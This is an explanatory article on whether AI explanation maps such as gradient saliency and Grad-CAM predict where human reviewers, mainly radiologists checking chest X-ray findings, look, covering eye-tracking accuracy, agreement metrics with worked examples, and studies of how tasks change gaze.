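# Do AI explanation maps predict where human reviewers look when they act on AI outputs?

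## What would it mean for an explanation map to predict where a reviewer looks?

An explanation map uses a picture or highlighting to show how much each part of an input influenced an AI model's output. It is usually a heatmap over a photograph or medical scan, with warm colours marking the parts with high influence scores. Developers show these maps to reviewers, who must accept, reject or correct the output, hoping that reviewers will judge it better if they can see what influenced it. For that to work, reviewers have to look at the marked places at some point. Researchers can measure eye movements fairly well, so they can test whether reviewers do.

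A radiologist is reviewing a chest X-ray in which an AI system has reported a nodule, a small round spot that may be an early cancer, in the upper part of one lung. The radiologist must accept or reject the finding. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar task. Three radiologists, with eleven, five and one years of experience, read 180 chest X-rays twice, once with boxes around suspected nodules and once without, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The boxes didn't come from a working AI. The researchers took the correct ones from the dataset's annotations and placed wrong ones by hand, so that 80% of the nodules had a box and 80% of the images without nodules had none. A box is also cruder than a heatmap, since it gives everything inside it equal weight. But the radiologists faced the same kind of decision,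 and the same measurements can be used with heatmaps.

### Three maps of the same X-ray

Three different heatmaps could go over that X-ray, and researchers call at least two of them "saliency maps", which causes much confusion.

An image saliency map predicts how likely people are to look at each place in an image. Researchers test the models that produce these maps by recording viewers' fixations, which are pauses of the eye on one place, typically for a few tenths of a second, and checking how well the model predicted them. Saliency used to mean only how conspicuous something is, but Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues note in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) that many newer models also take into account scene layout and the position of objects. On the chest X-ray, the bright metal of a pacemaker would probably score high on such a map, whatever the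 AI had found.

An explanation map's score, explanation saliency, describes the model, not the person viewing the image. If the model had learned to rely on a printed letter in the corner of the film, an accurate map would highlight that corner, where no radiologist has any reason to look for a nodule.

The gaze map records where one radiologist looked. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) made each map by placing a soft round blob, with a spread of one degree of visual angle, on every fixation, giving longer fixations more weight, and adding the blobs up. Five radiologists had each read the same 91 chest X-rays, so the researchers could compare each person's gaze map with the other four and with explanation maps.

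They did not expect a perfect match. A radiologist looks at many places to find out whether anything is wrong there, whereas an explanation method should highlight the places where a change would alter the model's output. If the model is good, those places are the abnormality itself. Most of a careful search covers healthy lung, so the gaze map from a good reading will include many areas that a good explanation map does not highlight.

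### How explanation maps are made

The simplest method takes a derivative. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from an imaginary classifier that is linear, so that its score for class $c$ on image $I$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. In that case the size of each weight in $w_c$ is the importance of the matching pixel. A real network is nothing like linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

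$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The explanation map is the absolute value of $w$ at every pixel (for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the colour channels). Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. A high value at a pixel means a tiny change there would move the class score a lot.

That is a narrower claim than "the model used this pixel". Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so a pixel whose brightening would lower the nodule score looks the same as one whose brightening would raise it. Where the model's score has levelled off, a region can matter a lot and still have a small derivative.

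Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues' *Grad-CAM* (2016), works further inside the network. Each convolutional layer in the network turns the image into feature maps, grids of numbers that are high wherever a learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because they reason that its patterns are the most meaningful ones that still have a position in the image. For the X-ray and the class "nodule", the procedure is as follows.

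1. Run the X-ray through the network and keep the last layer's feature maps, $A^1, A^2, \dots$, and the nodule score $y^c$ (before the network turns scores into probabilities).
2. Compute the derivative of $y^c$ with respect to every cell $(i,j)$ of every feature map.
3. Average those derivatives over the $Z$ cells of each feature map. The result is one weight per feature map, for how much that pattern pushes the nodule score up or down:

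$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Add the feature maps together with those weights, and set anything negative to zero (the function ReLU does this):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

5. Stretch the small grid to the size of the X-ray and colour it in.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two feature maps of four cells each, (4, 1, 0, 0) with weight 0.5 and (0, 5, 5, 0) with weight −0.2. Their weighted sum is (2, −0.5, −1, 0), and ReLU zeroes the negative values to give (2, 0, 0, 0). The third cell held evidence against a nodule, but it now looks the same as the fourth, which held no evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues sensibly use ReLU because they want the regions that support the class, and negative regions probably belong to other classes. They also found that the maps located objects less well without it.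 But evidence against a finding matters to a radiologist deciding whether to reject it, and a standard Grad-CAM map doesn't show that evidence.

The grid is also coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. On an X-ray 28 centimetres wide, each cell would be two centimetres across, which is larger than many nodules. Grad-CAM's advantage over the derivative maps is that it depends on the class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that pixel-level derivative methods gave nearly the same map for both animals, while Grad-CAM marked the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog". A chest X-ray model may have a dozen or more labels, each with its own map, so anyone comparing Grad-CAM with a radiologist's gaze has to choose one map or combine several. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues tried three ways of combining the maps for their model's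 14 labels, and an equal mix agreed best with gaze, perhaps because radiologists check for abnormalities that turn out not to be there.

Occlusion measures a model's sensitivity to each part of an image without calculating gradients. It covers part of the image with a grey square, runs the model again, records how much the output changes, and repeats this with the square in other positions. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) gives three examples. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball", since there was also a ball in the picture. In a photograph of a car, lettering on the bodywork produced the strongest response in one late layer, but covering the wheel worsened the classification most. In a scene with people and a dog, the strongest feature in that layer responded to the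 faces, but the classifier's output depended on the dog. A human viewer might well have looked at the lettering and the faces. Occlusion is slow because it requires a full run of the model for every position of the square. In the cat and dog photograph, Grad-CAM produced a map very similar to the occlusion map with a small fraction of the computation.

None of these three methods involves gaze. Simonyan and colleagues stress that their map needs only a classifier trained on image labels, and the same is true of the other two. Selvaraju and colleagues use "look" as a metaphor for a sum of weighted grids when they describe their heatmap as showing "where the model has to look to make the particular decision", but the phrase can lead readers to expect that a person would look there too. If an explanation map does predict a reviewer's gaze, the reason must be something other than the method's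 design.

### Shared evidence, capture and checking

There are three candidates for that something, and a single agreement score cannot tell them apart.

The model and the radiologist may rely on the same evidence. For example, the model's score might depend on a white spot in the lung, which the radiologist also looks at because radiologists look for such spots. The map would then predict the radiologist's gaze even if nobody displayed the map.

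The displayed map may attract the eye because a red blob on a grey film is probably the most conspicuous thing on the screen. This effect would be the same if the blob came from a random number generator instead of a neural network.

Or the radiologist may read the word "nodule", see the mark, and deliberately look there to check whether anything is underneath it. These are action-directed fixations, which gather information for the viewer's next act. The designers of explanation maps presumably hope for this kind of checking.

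The cleanest way to test whether a map and a radiologist rely on the same evidence is to hide the map. The radiologist judges the finding without any marks, and researchers then compare the map with where the radiologist looked. Any agreement beyond ordinary viewing habits must come from shared evidence, because a map that nobody has seen can't attract the eye or prompt a check. A second test shows the radiologist a false map, such as one from another patient or the true one flipped to the opposite lung. If the radiologist's gaze follows the marks to a place where the film has nothing of interest, shared evidence is not the reason.

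Capture and checking are harder to separate because both put the eyes on the mark, but timing helps somewhat. Capture should appear in the very first fixations and persist even when reviewers are told that the marks are random. Checking should fade when the reviewer knows the marks are worthless or when the decision doesn't depend on them. It should also involve longer looking, with the eyes moving back and forth between the mark and something to compare it with, such as the same spot on the other lung. None of these signs is conclusive alone, because an experienced radiologist could decide to check a mark within a fraction of a second, and a conspicuous blob could hold a viewer's gaze for a while unintentionally.

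In the study by Matsumoto and colleagues, on X-rays where the box was correct, the radiologists' eyes reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner with boxes on and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. Either capture or checking would explain the earlier arrival. Shared evidence also played a part. Without any boxes, each radiologist's median time to reach the nodule was still only 1.4 to 2.7 seconds, so a hidden box would have "predicted" gaze fairly well. All three radiologists did the boxed session first and the plain session at least two weeks later. Some of the difference may therefore come from practice or from having seen the films before, and the design can't separate those effects from the effect of the boxes.

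### What an eye tracker records

Most eye trackers are cameras with infrared lights. The light makes a small reflection on the front of the eye, and software works out the direction of gaze from the position of that reflection relative to the centre of the pupil (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, 2019). The viewer usually looks at a few known points first to calibrate the software. The tracker then produces a long list of screen positions with times attached.

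Software then applies rules to divide the list into fixations and saccades, the quick jumps between fixations. *Visual Harmony and Complexity Shape Subjective Judgments More than Detectable Overt Attention*, a webcam study, describes a typical set of defaults: about 30 samples a second, a speed threshold of 150 degrees per second above which the eye counts as moving, and fixations of 80 to 400 milliseconds. At 30 samples a second, an 80-millisecond fixation rests on two or three data points. The software cuts short or splits any fixation longer than 400 milliseconds, and long fixations are most likely when someone is working hard at a difficult image. A study of careful checking could therefore lose part of its effect before the analysis begins.

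The researcher next draws areas of interest, regions of the screen for which to count the looking. For the nodule case the obvious ones are the nodule, the rest of each lung, and the text of the AI's finding. Most of the evidence about reviewers comes down to four measures:

- Dwell time is the total time the gaze spends in a region. Matsumoto and colleagues counted the nodule's box plus a margin of 50 pixels.
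- Time to first fixation is the delay between the image appearing and the gaze first entering the region.
- Transitions are moves of the gaze from one area of interest to another, for example from the AI's text to the nodule and back.
- Coverage is the share of the relevant image area that the gaze has passed over. Matsumoto and colleagues divided the lungs into 50-pixel squares and counted the squares that the gaze path crossed, again with a 50-pixel margin.

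Each measure depends on choices about how to define it. A wider margin around the nodule increases dwell time and reduces time to first fixation, even when the eye movements are the same. Coverage defined by the gaze path includes squares that the eye only crossed during a saccade, when it takes in very little. In the Matsumoto study, coverage rose by 10.5 percentage points with boxes on, but the radiologists also spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image, and a longer reading gives a longer path that crosses more squares.

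How far to trust a measured gaze position depends on the equipment's accuracy, which is the average distance between the measured and true points of gaze, and its precision, which is the scatter in the measurements when the eye holds still. Both are given in degrees of visual angle. *Online eye tracking and real-time sentence processing* equates four degrees to about four centimetres at 60 centimetres from the screen.

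*A new comprehensive eye-tracking test battery concurrently evaluating the Pupil Labs glasses* recorded the same people with an EyeLink 1000, a common laboratory tracker, and with wearable glasses. The average error was 0.57 degrees for the EyeLink and 0.82 for the glasses, with scatter of 0.19 and 0.31. The glasses also lost calibration, and their error grew by 30% after four and a half minutes, a short time in a reading session. Measured errors can be much larger than manufacturers' figures. In *Evaluation of the Wearable Eye Tracker Pupil Labs Neon*, the screen-based Tobii Pro Fusion had an error of 1.23 degrees, against the 0.3 degrees its manufacturer gives for optimal conditions, and the wearable Neon had an error of 1.41. The wearable tracker was slightly less accurate in both comparisons, but it lets the reviewer walk around. Accuracy also tends to be best for targets near the middle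 of the field, as *Evaluating the Tobii Pro Glasses 2 and 3* confirmed with seated viewers, so gaze at the edges of the lungs tends to be measured less accurately.

Eye-tracking accuracy varies widely across ordinary webcams. Kaduk, Goeke and colleagues (2023), in *Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards*, reported an error of 1.4 degrees for one system, about half a degree worse than the EyeLink they ran alongside it. The three methods in *Deep learning models for webcam eye tracking in online experiments* had errors of 2.44 to 3.70 degrees, and *Online eye tracking and real-time sentence processing* cites an earlier test with an error of 4.16 degrees. Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis (2026), in *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking*, still describe webcam performance as sensitive to the device and the experimental set-up. An error of four centimetres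 is small enough to identify which part of the lung a radiologist was looking at, but too large to tell whether they were looking at a one-centimetre nodule.

The larger limit, which better equipment can't remove, is that gaze shows where someone looked and not what they understood. The classic demonstration is an early X-ray study by Kundel and Nodine, which Brunyé and colleagues recount. Radiologists searched chest films for nodules, and the researchers sorted their errors by gaze. In about 30% of errors, the radiologist never fixated the nodule. In about 25%, the gaze came within 2.8 degrees of it but for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine took as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the gaze stayed longer, which they took as a wrong decision about something the radiologist had picked out. The 600-millisecond cutoff between not recognising and misjudging is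 debatable, but wherever it is set, about 70% of the errors happened with the gaze on or near the nodule.

A missing or late fixation also does not prove that a radiologist missed a spot. Brunyé and colleagues describe a model in which an expert often detects a cancer on a mammogram in the first overall impression, before any scanning. A long fixation can have several meanings. In their table of measures, they link fixation duration to the difficulty of the material, the value of the information there, and the planning of the next eye movement. A radiologist who looks for a long time at the area under the AI's mark may therefore find the mark convincing or confusing.

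### How researchers score the agreement

Testing whether an explanation map predicts gaze requires a score that compares the map with a heatmap of where people looked. The usual scores come from research on image saliency, and Bylinskii and colleagues give the standard account of them. The same scores can compare other kinds of heatmaps, so it matters which two a study compared. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) uses them to compare explanation maps from one network with those from another, so a high score there is not evidence about where people look.

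Correlation treats the explanation map $P$ and the smoothed gaze map $Q$ as two lists of numbers, one pair per pixel, and computes Pearson's coefficient:

$$CC = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(P,Q)}{\sigma(P)\,\sigma(Q)}$$

It runs from −1 to +1. Marking a place that nobody looked at costs as much as missing a place where they did.

Normalised scanpath saliency, or NSS, uses the fixations themselves. Rescale the map so that its mean is zero and its standard deviation is one, then average the rescaled values at the $N$ fixated points:

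$$NSS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{fixated}} \frac{P_i - \mu(P)}{\sigma(P)}$$

Zero is chance. A score of 1 means that fixations landed, on average, where the map was one standard deviation above its own mean.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a map's values separate the points people fixated from comparison points. The curve is drawn by lowering a threshold through the map's values and plotting the share of fixations above it against the share of comparison points above it. The area equals the chance that a fixated point has a higher map value than a comparison point, with ties counting half, so guessing scores 0.5. Because AUC depends only on the ranking of the values, a map with low values spread over half the image can still score well if its peaks are in the right places, whereas its NSS would drop.

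People tend to look near the middle of an image whatever it shows (the centre bias), so a map with a blob in the middle can do well on all three scores even if it contains no information about the image. The centre-corrected version of AUC, usually called shuffled AUC, takes its comparison points from places where people fixated *other* images. A centre blob then gets about 0.5, because it covers the comparison points as well as it covers the real fixations. The correction also lowers the score of a map that marks the middle for a good reason.

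The fair ceiling for a map is the score that other viewers' gaze would get, which is below a perfect score because people don't fully agree on where to look. Bylinskii and colleagues calculated such reference points for 300 photographs, each with fixations from 39 people who looked for two seconds with no task (free viewing).

| What stands in for the map | Correlation | NSS | AUC | Centre-corrected AUC |
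|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited other viewers (estimated) | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| One other viewer | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| A blob in the centre | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Fixations from a different image | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same value everywhere | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the AUC column, human gaze scores 0.80 and a meaningless blob scores 0.78. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from an explanation map's AUC of 0.78 unless the study also reports a baseline.

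Chest X-rays are worse in this respect because they all look alike. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.632 between one radiologist's gaze map and the average of the other four. A filled-in outline of the lung region, with no other information, scored 0.637. After they subtracted the correlation with a typical gaze map, adjusted to the position of the lungs on each film, agreement between radiologists fell to 0.028 and the lung outline's score fell to −0.187. Centre-corrected AUC between radiologists was 0.558. So most of what radiologists share on these films is the habit of looking at lungs, and the part specific to one patient's film is small. Matching another radiologist's score after the correction is therefore an achievable but low standard for explanation maps.

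*Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) gives a second estimate of the ceiling, from 41 chest X-rays that five radiologists each described while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Correlations between radiologists' gaze trajectories averaged 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. The paper takes this as a sign of consistent inspection routines from clinical training, which is reasonable, but one would also expect similar trajectories from any five people viewing the same X-ray. The Bigolin Lanfredi figures suggest that viewing the same image accounts for a good part of the correlation.

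The scores can also disagree about which map is best. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) found that rankings of image saliency models varied greatly between scores. The best map depended so heavily on the score that maps from different models optimized for the same score looked more alike than maps from one model optimized for different scores. Some disagreement remained even after the maps were made comparable. One score is therefore not enough, and a study that reports only its most favorable score should carry less weight.

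### A worked example

In this invented example, an X-ray is divided into four regions, and the explanation map for "nodule" gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. A radiologist views the X-ray twice, first without a task and then to accept or reject the AI's finding. The last two columns show the share of dwell time in each region during each viewing.

| Region | Explanation weight | Free viewing | Accept or reject |
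|---|---|---|---|
| Around the reported nodule | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Rest of that lung | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Heart and centre of the chest | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Same height in the opposite lung | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Every column averages 0.25, so an entry's deviation is its value minus 0.25. To get the correlation, we multiply the map's deviations by the gaze deviations, add the products, and divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared deviations. In free viewing, this gives $0.07 / \sqrt{0.11 \times 0.05}$, or about +0.94. When the radiologist has to act, it gives $-0.07 / \sqrt{0.11 \times 0.09}$, or about −0.70.

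To compute NSS, we subtract the mean from each weight and divide by the standard deviation of 0.166, which gives +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. We then average these values using the dwell shares, treating each tenth of the looking time as one fixation. The results are about +0.42 and −0.42. The NSS values are equal in size and opposite in sign, but the correlations are not, because correlation also divides by the standard deviation of the dwell shares. The AUC values, with comparison points spread evenly over the four regions, are 0.61 and 0.39.

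The same map of the same film predicts gaze very well in one condition and worse than chance in the other. The numbers are made up to show that this can happen, and how much real viewers change when they have to act would need to be measured. But the radiologist in the last column is behaving reasonably. One look at the reported spot may be enough to see that something is there, and the radiologist then spends the time on the opposite lung, checking whether the same shadow appears on both sides and is just anatomy. The map may still be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model used, because it isn't meant to predict where someone would look to check the model's output.

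The +0.94 may also be misleading, because it could reflect how this radiologist views every chest film. Suppose the radiologist divides free-viewing time as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on every film, with or without a nodule. The map would then get the same +0.94 against the gaze on any other patient's film. Its centre-corrected AUC would be exactly 0.5, because the comparison points would have the same distribution as the real fixations.

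## How much does having to act change where people look?

In the invented example, the radiologist looked mostly at the reported nodule when there was nothing to decide, but mostly at the opposite lung when there was a decision to make. Real viewers also change where they look when given a task, and how much they change depends on the image and the task. The most famous evidence for this change comes from one person viewing one painting. Later experiments are larger, but nearly all of them had people do tasks such as counting or searching with pictures, without any AI output to judge.

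### Predicting gaze when there is no task

Researchers mostly build and test image saliency models on free viewing, so this section starts with how well the models do there. In *Human versus Computer Vision*, a single-author preprint from August, Sirotkina (2026) tested six models against webcam recordings of where 2,993 American adults looked as they viewed news photographs at home for five seconds each. Four of the models are deep networks trained on recordings of human attention. The other two are older detectors that calculate a map from image statistics such as contrast, without any gaze data. Sirotkina also tested all six on a standard laboratory dataset of 15 young adults viewing natural scenes.

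| What predicts the gaze | News photographs, AUC | News photographs, centre-corrected AUC | Laboratory scenes, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blob in the centre | 0.715 | 0.502 | 0.828 |
| Four deep networks | 0.681 to 0.692 | 0.534 to 0.543 | 0.878 to 0.905 |
| Two contrast detectors | 0.549 to 0.563 | 0.513 to 0.522 | 0.643 to 0.678 |
| A map of other viewers' gaze | 0.735 | 0.547 | 0.912 |

On the news photographs, a plain blob predicts gaze better than every network does. After the centre correction, the networks come close to the ceiling set by other viewers' gaze. But there was very little to predict beyond the blob, since predictions based on other viewers' gaze get only about five more rankings in a hundred right than the blob does.

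The laboratory scores look far better, partly because they aren't corrected for people's tendency to look at the middle of the picture. About 67% of the laboratory gaze fell in a circle around the middle, against 46% at home. The central blob alone scores 0.828, and the networks score 0.05 to 0.08 higher.

Webcams are also less accurate than laboratory equipment, with a typical error of 3.72 degrees against 0.76, according to Sirotkina. An error that large lowers every score in the webcam columns, except perhaps the blob's. But it can't fully explain the blob's lead, which held even among the tenth of viewers whom the webcam recorded most precisely.

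Two of the network designs, DeepGazeIIE and TranSalNet, also had the laboratory set in their training data, which should raise their scores on it. The effect is probably small for TranSalNet, because its two versions scored 0.879 and 0.881 there, while UNISAL, which Sirotkina doesn't list as trained on that set, scored 0.878. The remaining differences are in the pictures (news versus natural scenes) and the people, and the comparison can't separate their effects. A saliency model's score of 0.9 on a laboratory benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do on other images with other viewers.

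A map of where people look also leaves out how long they look. Museum visitors aged 75 and over held each fixation 23% longer than visitors aged 19 to 34 and made 17% fewer fixations, though both groups looked at much the same places. Older adults' fixations were slightly shorter than young adults' in only one data set, where viewers had to judge after each scene whether a small patch had appeared in it. That data set had just 58 viewers in three age groups, so this is at most a hint that a task can override a viewing habit.

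Newer models predict the order of fixations as well as their places. Agrawal, Bethge and Kümmerer (2026), in *DeepGaze3.5-VL*, started from a vision-language model, the kind of network that can answer questions about pictures. They trained it further to output each fixation as a pair of two-digit numbers, for how far across and how far down the image it falls. The model receives the fixations a viewer has made so far and gives a probability to every possible next one. Their score is information gain, in bits per fixation:

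$$IG = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{p_{\text{model}}(f_i)}{p_{\text{centre}}(f_i)}$$

Here $f_i$ is the place of the $i$-th fixation, $p_{\text{model}}$ is the probability the model gave it, and $p_{\text{centre}}$ is the probability from a map of centre bias alone. A score of one bit means the model typically gives the fixated place twice the probability the centre map does. DeepGaze3.5-VL reaches 2.18 bits on the laboratory scenes, or about 4.5 times the centre map's probability. Its predecessor, DeepGaze III, reaches 1.49 bits even after Agrawal and colleagues retrained it with a larger image encoder.

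They also trained a version that could not learn from the order of a viewer's earlier fixations. It started at about 2.7 bits and fell to about 0.25 by the twelfth fixation. The full model's performance stayed roughly level, because a person's earlier fixations help a lot in predicting the next one. People make three or four fixations a second, so within about four seconds a fixed map of a picture loses most of its power to predict the next fixation. An explanation map is also fixed. Chest X-ray readings last longer than four seconds, since the boxes alone added 4.9 seconds per film in the study by Matsumoto and colleagues. Even a map that marks exactly the right evidence would therefore probably predict the start of a review better than the rest of it.

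### One painting, seven questions

Alfred Yarbus, a Soviet psychologist, published the classic demonstration that a viewer's task changes where they look. He showed one viewer Ilya Repin's painting *They Did Not Expect Him*, in which a man back from exile walks in on his family. The viewer saw it seven times for three minutes each, a day or two apart, with a different instruction every time. The instructions included giving the people's ages, remembering their clothes, and estimating how long the visitor had been away. The viewer's eye movements differed strikingly between instructions. Yarbus concluded that people look at the parts of a picture that "carry or may carry essential or useful information".

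Yarbus's seven tracks came from one person, who had an optical device attached to the eye and could barely move their head, though writers often cite this as a finding about his "observers". In *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026) repeated the experiment with 144 people and a modern tracker. Participants looked for as long as they liked and solved logic puzzles between viewings.

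When viewers were told only to look carefully, they spent about a third of their time on the background, which covers 56.5% of the canvas. When they had to estimate how long the visitor had been away, they spent more than half their time on him. When asked what the family had been doing before he came in, they spent about 30% on the children and 15% on the furniture. They almost ignored the furniture when answering the questions about ages, clothes and the visitor's absence.

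Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with free viewing first, so some of the differences could come from growing familiarity with the painting. But attention to the furniture was high in the second task, low in the third, and kept alternating until the last. Familiarity can't easily explain this pattern because it builds up steadily, whereas the instructions switched back and forth in the same way.

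An earlier replication by DeAngelus and Pelz, with 17 viewers, is a reason to be cautious about the exact percentages. Their viewers spent about half of their time on the furniture, mainly the tabletop, when working out what the family had been doing. Fačevicová and colleagues found 15%. They think the gap may come from how each team drew its areas of interest, because the children sit right beside the table. If they are right, moving the border between two areas shifted about a third of the looking time. The same could happen with a nodule and the rib next to it.

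The two replications also differ on free viewing. DeAngelus and Pelz's viewers spent almost no time looking at the background, while viewers in the newer study spent a third of their time on it. This makes free viewing hard to use as a neutral baseline for measuring the effect of a task. People told just to look probably set themselves a task that the researcher doesn't know about.

### Guessing the task from the gaze

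If a task changes gaze reliably, someone should be able to infer the task from the eye movements alone. Greene, Liu and Wolfe (2012), in *Reconsidering Yarbus*, tested this with photographs that people viewed for ten seconds under one of four tasks. Their classifier identified the picture and the viewer better than chance, but it couldn't identify the task. Human judges who studied the recorded eye movements also failed, and letting people view the photographs for a full minute made no real difference.

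Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, ran a different classifier on the same data and identified the task correctly 34.12% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then had 21 people view 15 scenes, including the Repin, under Yarbus's seven questions, and got 24.21%, compared with 14.29% by chance. Neither result is likely to be luck, but a method that is wrong about two times out of three is weak evidence that gaze reveals what someone is trying to do. Haji-Abolhassani and Clark later repeated Greene's experiment and recovered the task by modelling the order in which the eyes moved from place to place.

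Fačevicová and colleagues reached 51.7% accuracy on the seven tasks with a simple classifier and no information about the order of fixations, probably because of the inputs they chose. Greene and colleagues had used summary measures, such as the number of fixations, their average length and how much of the picture they covered. The newer classifier used the share of time spent on the man, the mother, the children and other parts of a single painting, so it could learn that a long time on the man indicates the question about his absence. That rule doesn't apply to other pictures, so a classifier that has to work across 15 scenes can't use it.

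The dispute arises largely from the choice of measurements. A task changes what people look at much more than it changes how their eyes move in general. *The Changing Landscape*, a 2019 review, describes an experiment by Castelhano and colleagues in which the task affected where people fixated but not how long each fixation lasted.

People sometimes look in the same places for two different tasks. In *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival*, people watched simulated vehicles approach and judged either their speed or how soon they would arrive. For both judgements, they mostly looked near the middle of the vehicle's front and followed it as it approached. A classifier using their gaze data identified the judgement correctly 48% of the time, no better than chance. In a study by Malcolm and colleagues, by contrast, people looked more at the upper half of faces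 when matching them by identity and more at the lower half when matching them by expression. Presumably, gaze differs when the two tasks need information from different places.

### Looking at what the next act needs

Sharp vision covers only a small area around the point of fixation, so a person who needs a detail has to aim their eyes at it. Land, Hayhoe and their colleagues recorded the gaze of people making tea and sandwiches. According to the summary of that work in *Task-dependence in scene perception* (Backhaus, Engbert and colleagues, 2020), people mostly look at whatever their hands need next, just in time. Occasionally they make a "look-ahead" fixation on something they will need a few steps later. Someone about to butter bread would look at the knife before reaching for it and might glance at the jam, but would pay little attention to a bright cereal box beside them.

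These are the simplest action-directed fixations. A reviewer's next action is a decision, and the useful place to look is whatever could still change that decision, such as the opposite lung in the invented example.

Backhaus and colleagues also describe a study that recorded gaze while people found their way across a campus and while people watched video of the walk from a head-mounted camera. The walkers looked slightly below the horizon and the watchers slightly above it. Walkers spent more time looking at the path just ahead and less at distant objects, and they were less likely to look at pedestrians coming towards them. Walkers had reason to watch the path because they could trip. They probably looked at pedestrians less out of politeness, since it is easier to stare at a stranger on video. A screen also shows less of the scene than a walker sees, so the need to act can't explain the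 whole difference.

### When the conspicuous thing is also the useful one

Defenders of image saliency can reasonably reply that a saliency map could predict a good part of where people look during a task, even if nobody looks at things because they stand out. Most tasks concern objects, and objects tend to stand out from their surroundings. The reply is stronger for modern networks, which are trained on gaze data and so learn to predict that people will look at faces and other people.

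The main experiment by Backhaus and colleagues tests this well. Thirty-two students wearing eye-tracking glasses stood in front of a large screen and saw photographs for eight seconds each, nearly all of them containing both people and animals. Depending on the block, they had to count the people, count the animals, guess the country or guess the time of day, and they earned a little money for each right answer. The researchers then measured how well the fixations could be predicted from the gaze of other students with the same instruction, and how well DeepGaze II, an older model related to DeepGaze3.5-VL, could predict them from the picture alone. The scores are again in bits per fixation, but the baseline is a map that treats every place as equally likely. This is easier to beat than a centre map, so the scores can't be compared with those of Agrawal and colleagues.

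| Instruction | Gain from other viewers' gaze | Gain from the saliency model |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the country | 0.936 | 0.726 |
| Guess the time of day | 0.830 | 0.562 |
| Count the people | 1.187 | 0.434 |
| Count the animals | 0.745 | −0.101 |

When viewers guess the country, the saliency model predicts where they look 78% as well as other viewers' gaze does. When they count people, it does 37% as well, and when they count animals, it does worse than no map. Both counting tasks used the same pool of photographs and the same kind of act, so the gap must come mostly from what people were counting. Viewers tend to look at people in a photograph anyway, so a model trained on free viewing will mark them. It is less likely to mark a bird near the edge. After the first second or so, the animal counters did look furthest from the centre.

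During the first 400 milliseconds, people looked about the same distance from the centre in all four tasks, but after that the distance differed between tasks. Fixations averaged 233 to 249 milliseconds throughout, which fits the finding that the task affects where people look more than how long each fixation lasts.

Saliency models may predict what people judge to be salient better than they predict free viewing. In *What do saliency models predict?*, Koehler, Guo and colleagues (2014) used 800 photographs and tracked the gaze of three groups. One group viewed freely, one searched for a named object, and one judged whether the left or right half of the picture was more salient. Another 100 people picked the most salient spot. The three models in the study did best at predicting those picks and the gaze of the people judging salience. The models were standard for the time, and the eye-tracking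 groups were small (19 to 22 people each, according to Eckstein (2020), who released the data). Still, the result makes sense, since the models estimate what stands out and these participants were asked to judge that.

*Oculomotor routines for perceptual judgments* describes another approach, "meaning maps", which predict gaze from how much meaning each part of a scene carries instead of from features such as colour or edges. In *Low-level factors increase gaze-guidance under cognitive load* (2022), however, a saliency model called GBVS predicted fixations better than a language-based model of meaning did. The viewers explored scenes without knowing which object they would have to find in a later trial, and GBVS's advantage grew as their mental load increased.

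Part of GBVS's success may be the centre bias again, because the model favours the middle of any picture. Hayes and Henderson point out that saliency models carry spatial biases like this. The viewers also had no particular object in mind yet, and the study itself suggests that a model of meaning might do better once they had. The finding about mental load matters more for review. If it holds outside the laboratory, a radiologist with a long list of cases and a ringing phone would look more at whatever is conspicuous and less at what matters for the decision.

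Image saliency predicts where people look during a task when the task concerns things they look at anyway, but it can fail completely when the task concerns something else in the same picture.

### Models that take the task as an input

Several recent models are designed to predict where people look during a given task. According to *Human Scanpath Prediction in Target-Present Visual Search with Semantic-Foveal Bayesian Attention* (2025), the field began to grow quickly with COCO-Search18, the first large dataset of eye movements recorded while people searched photographs for a named object.

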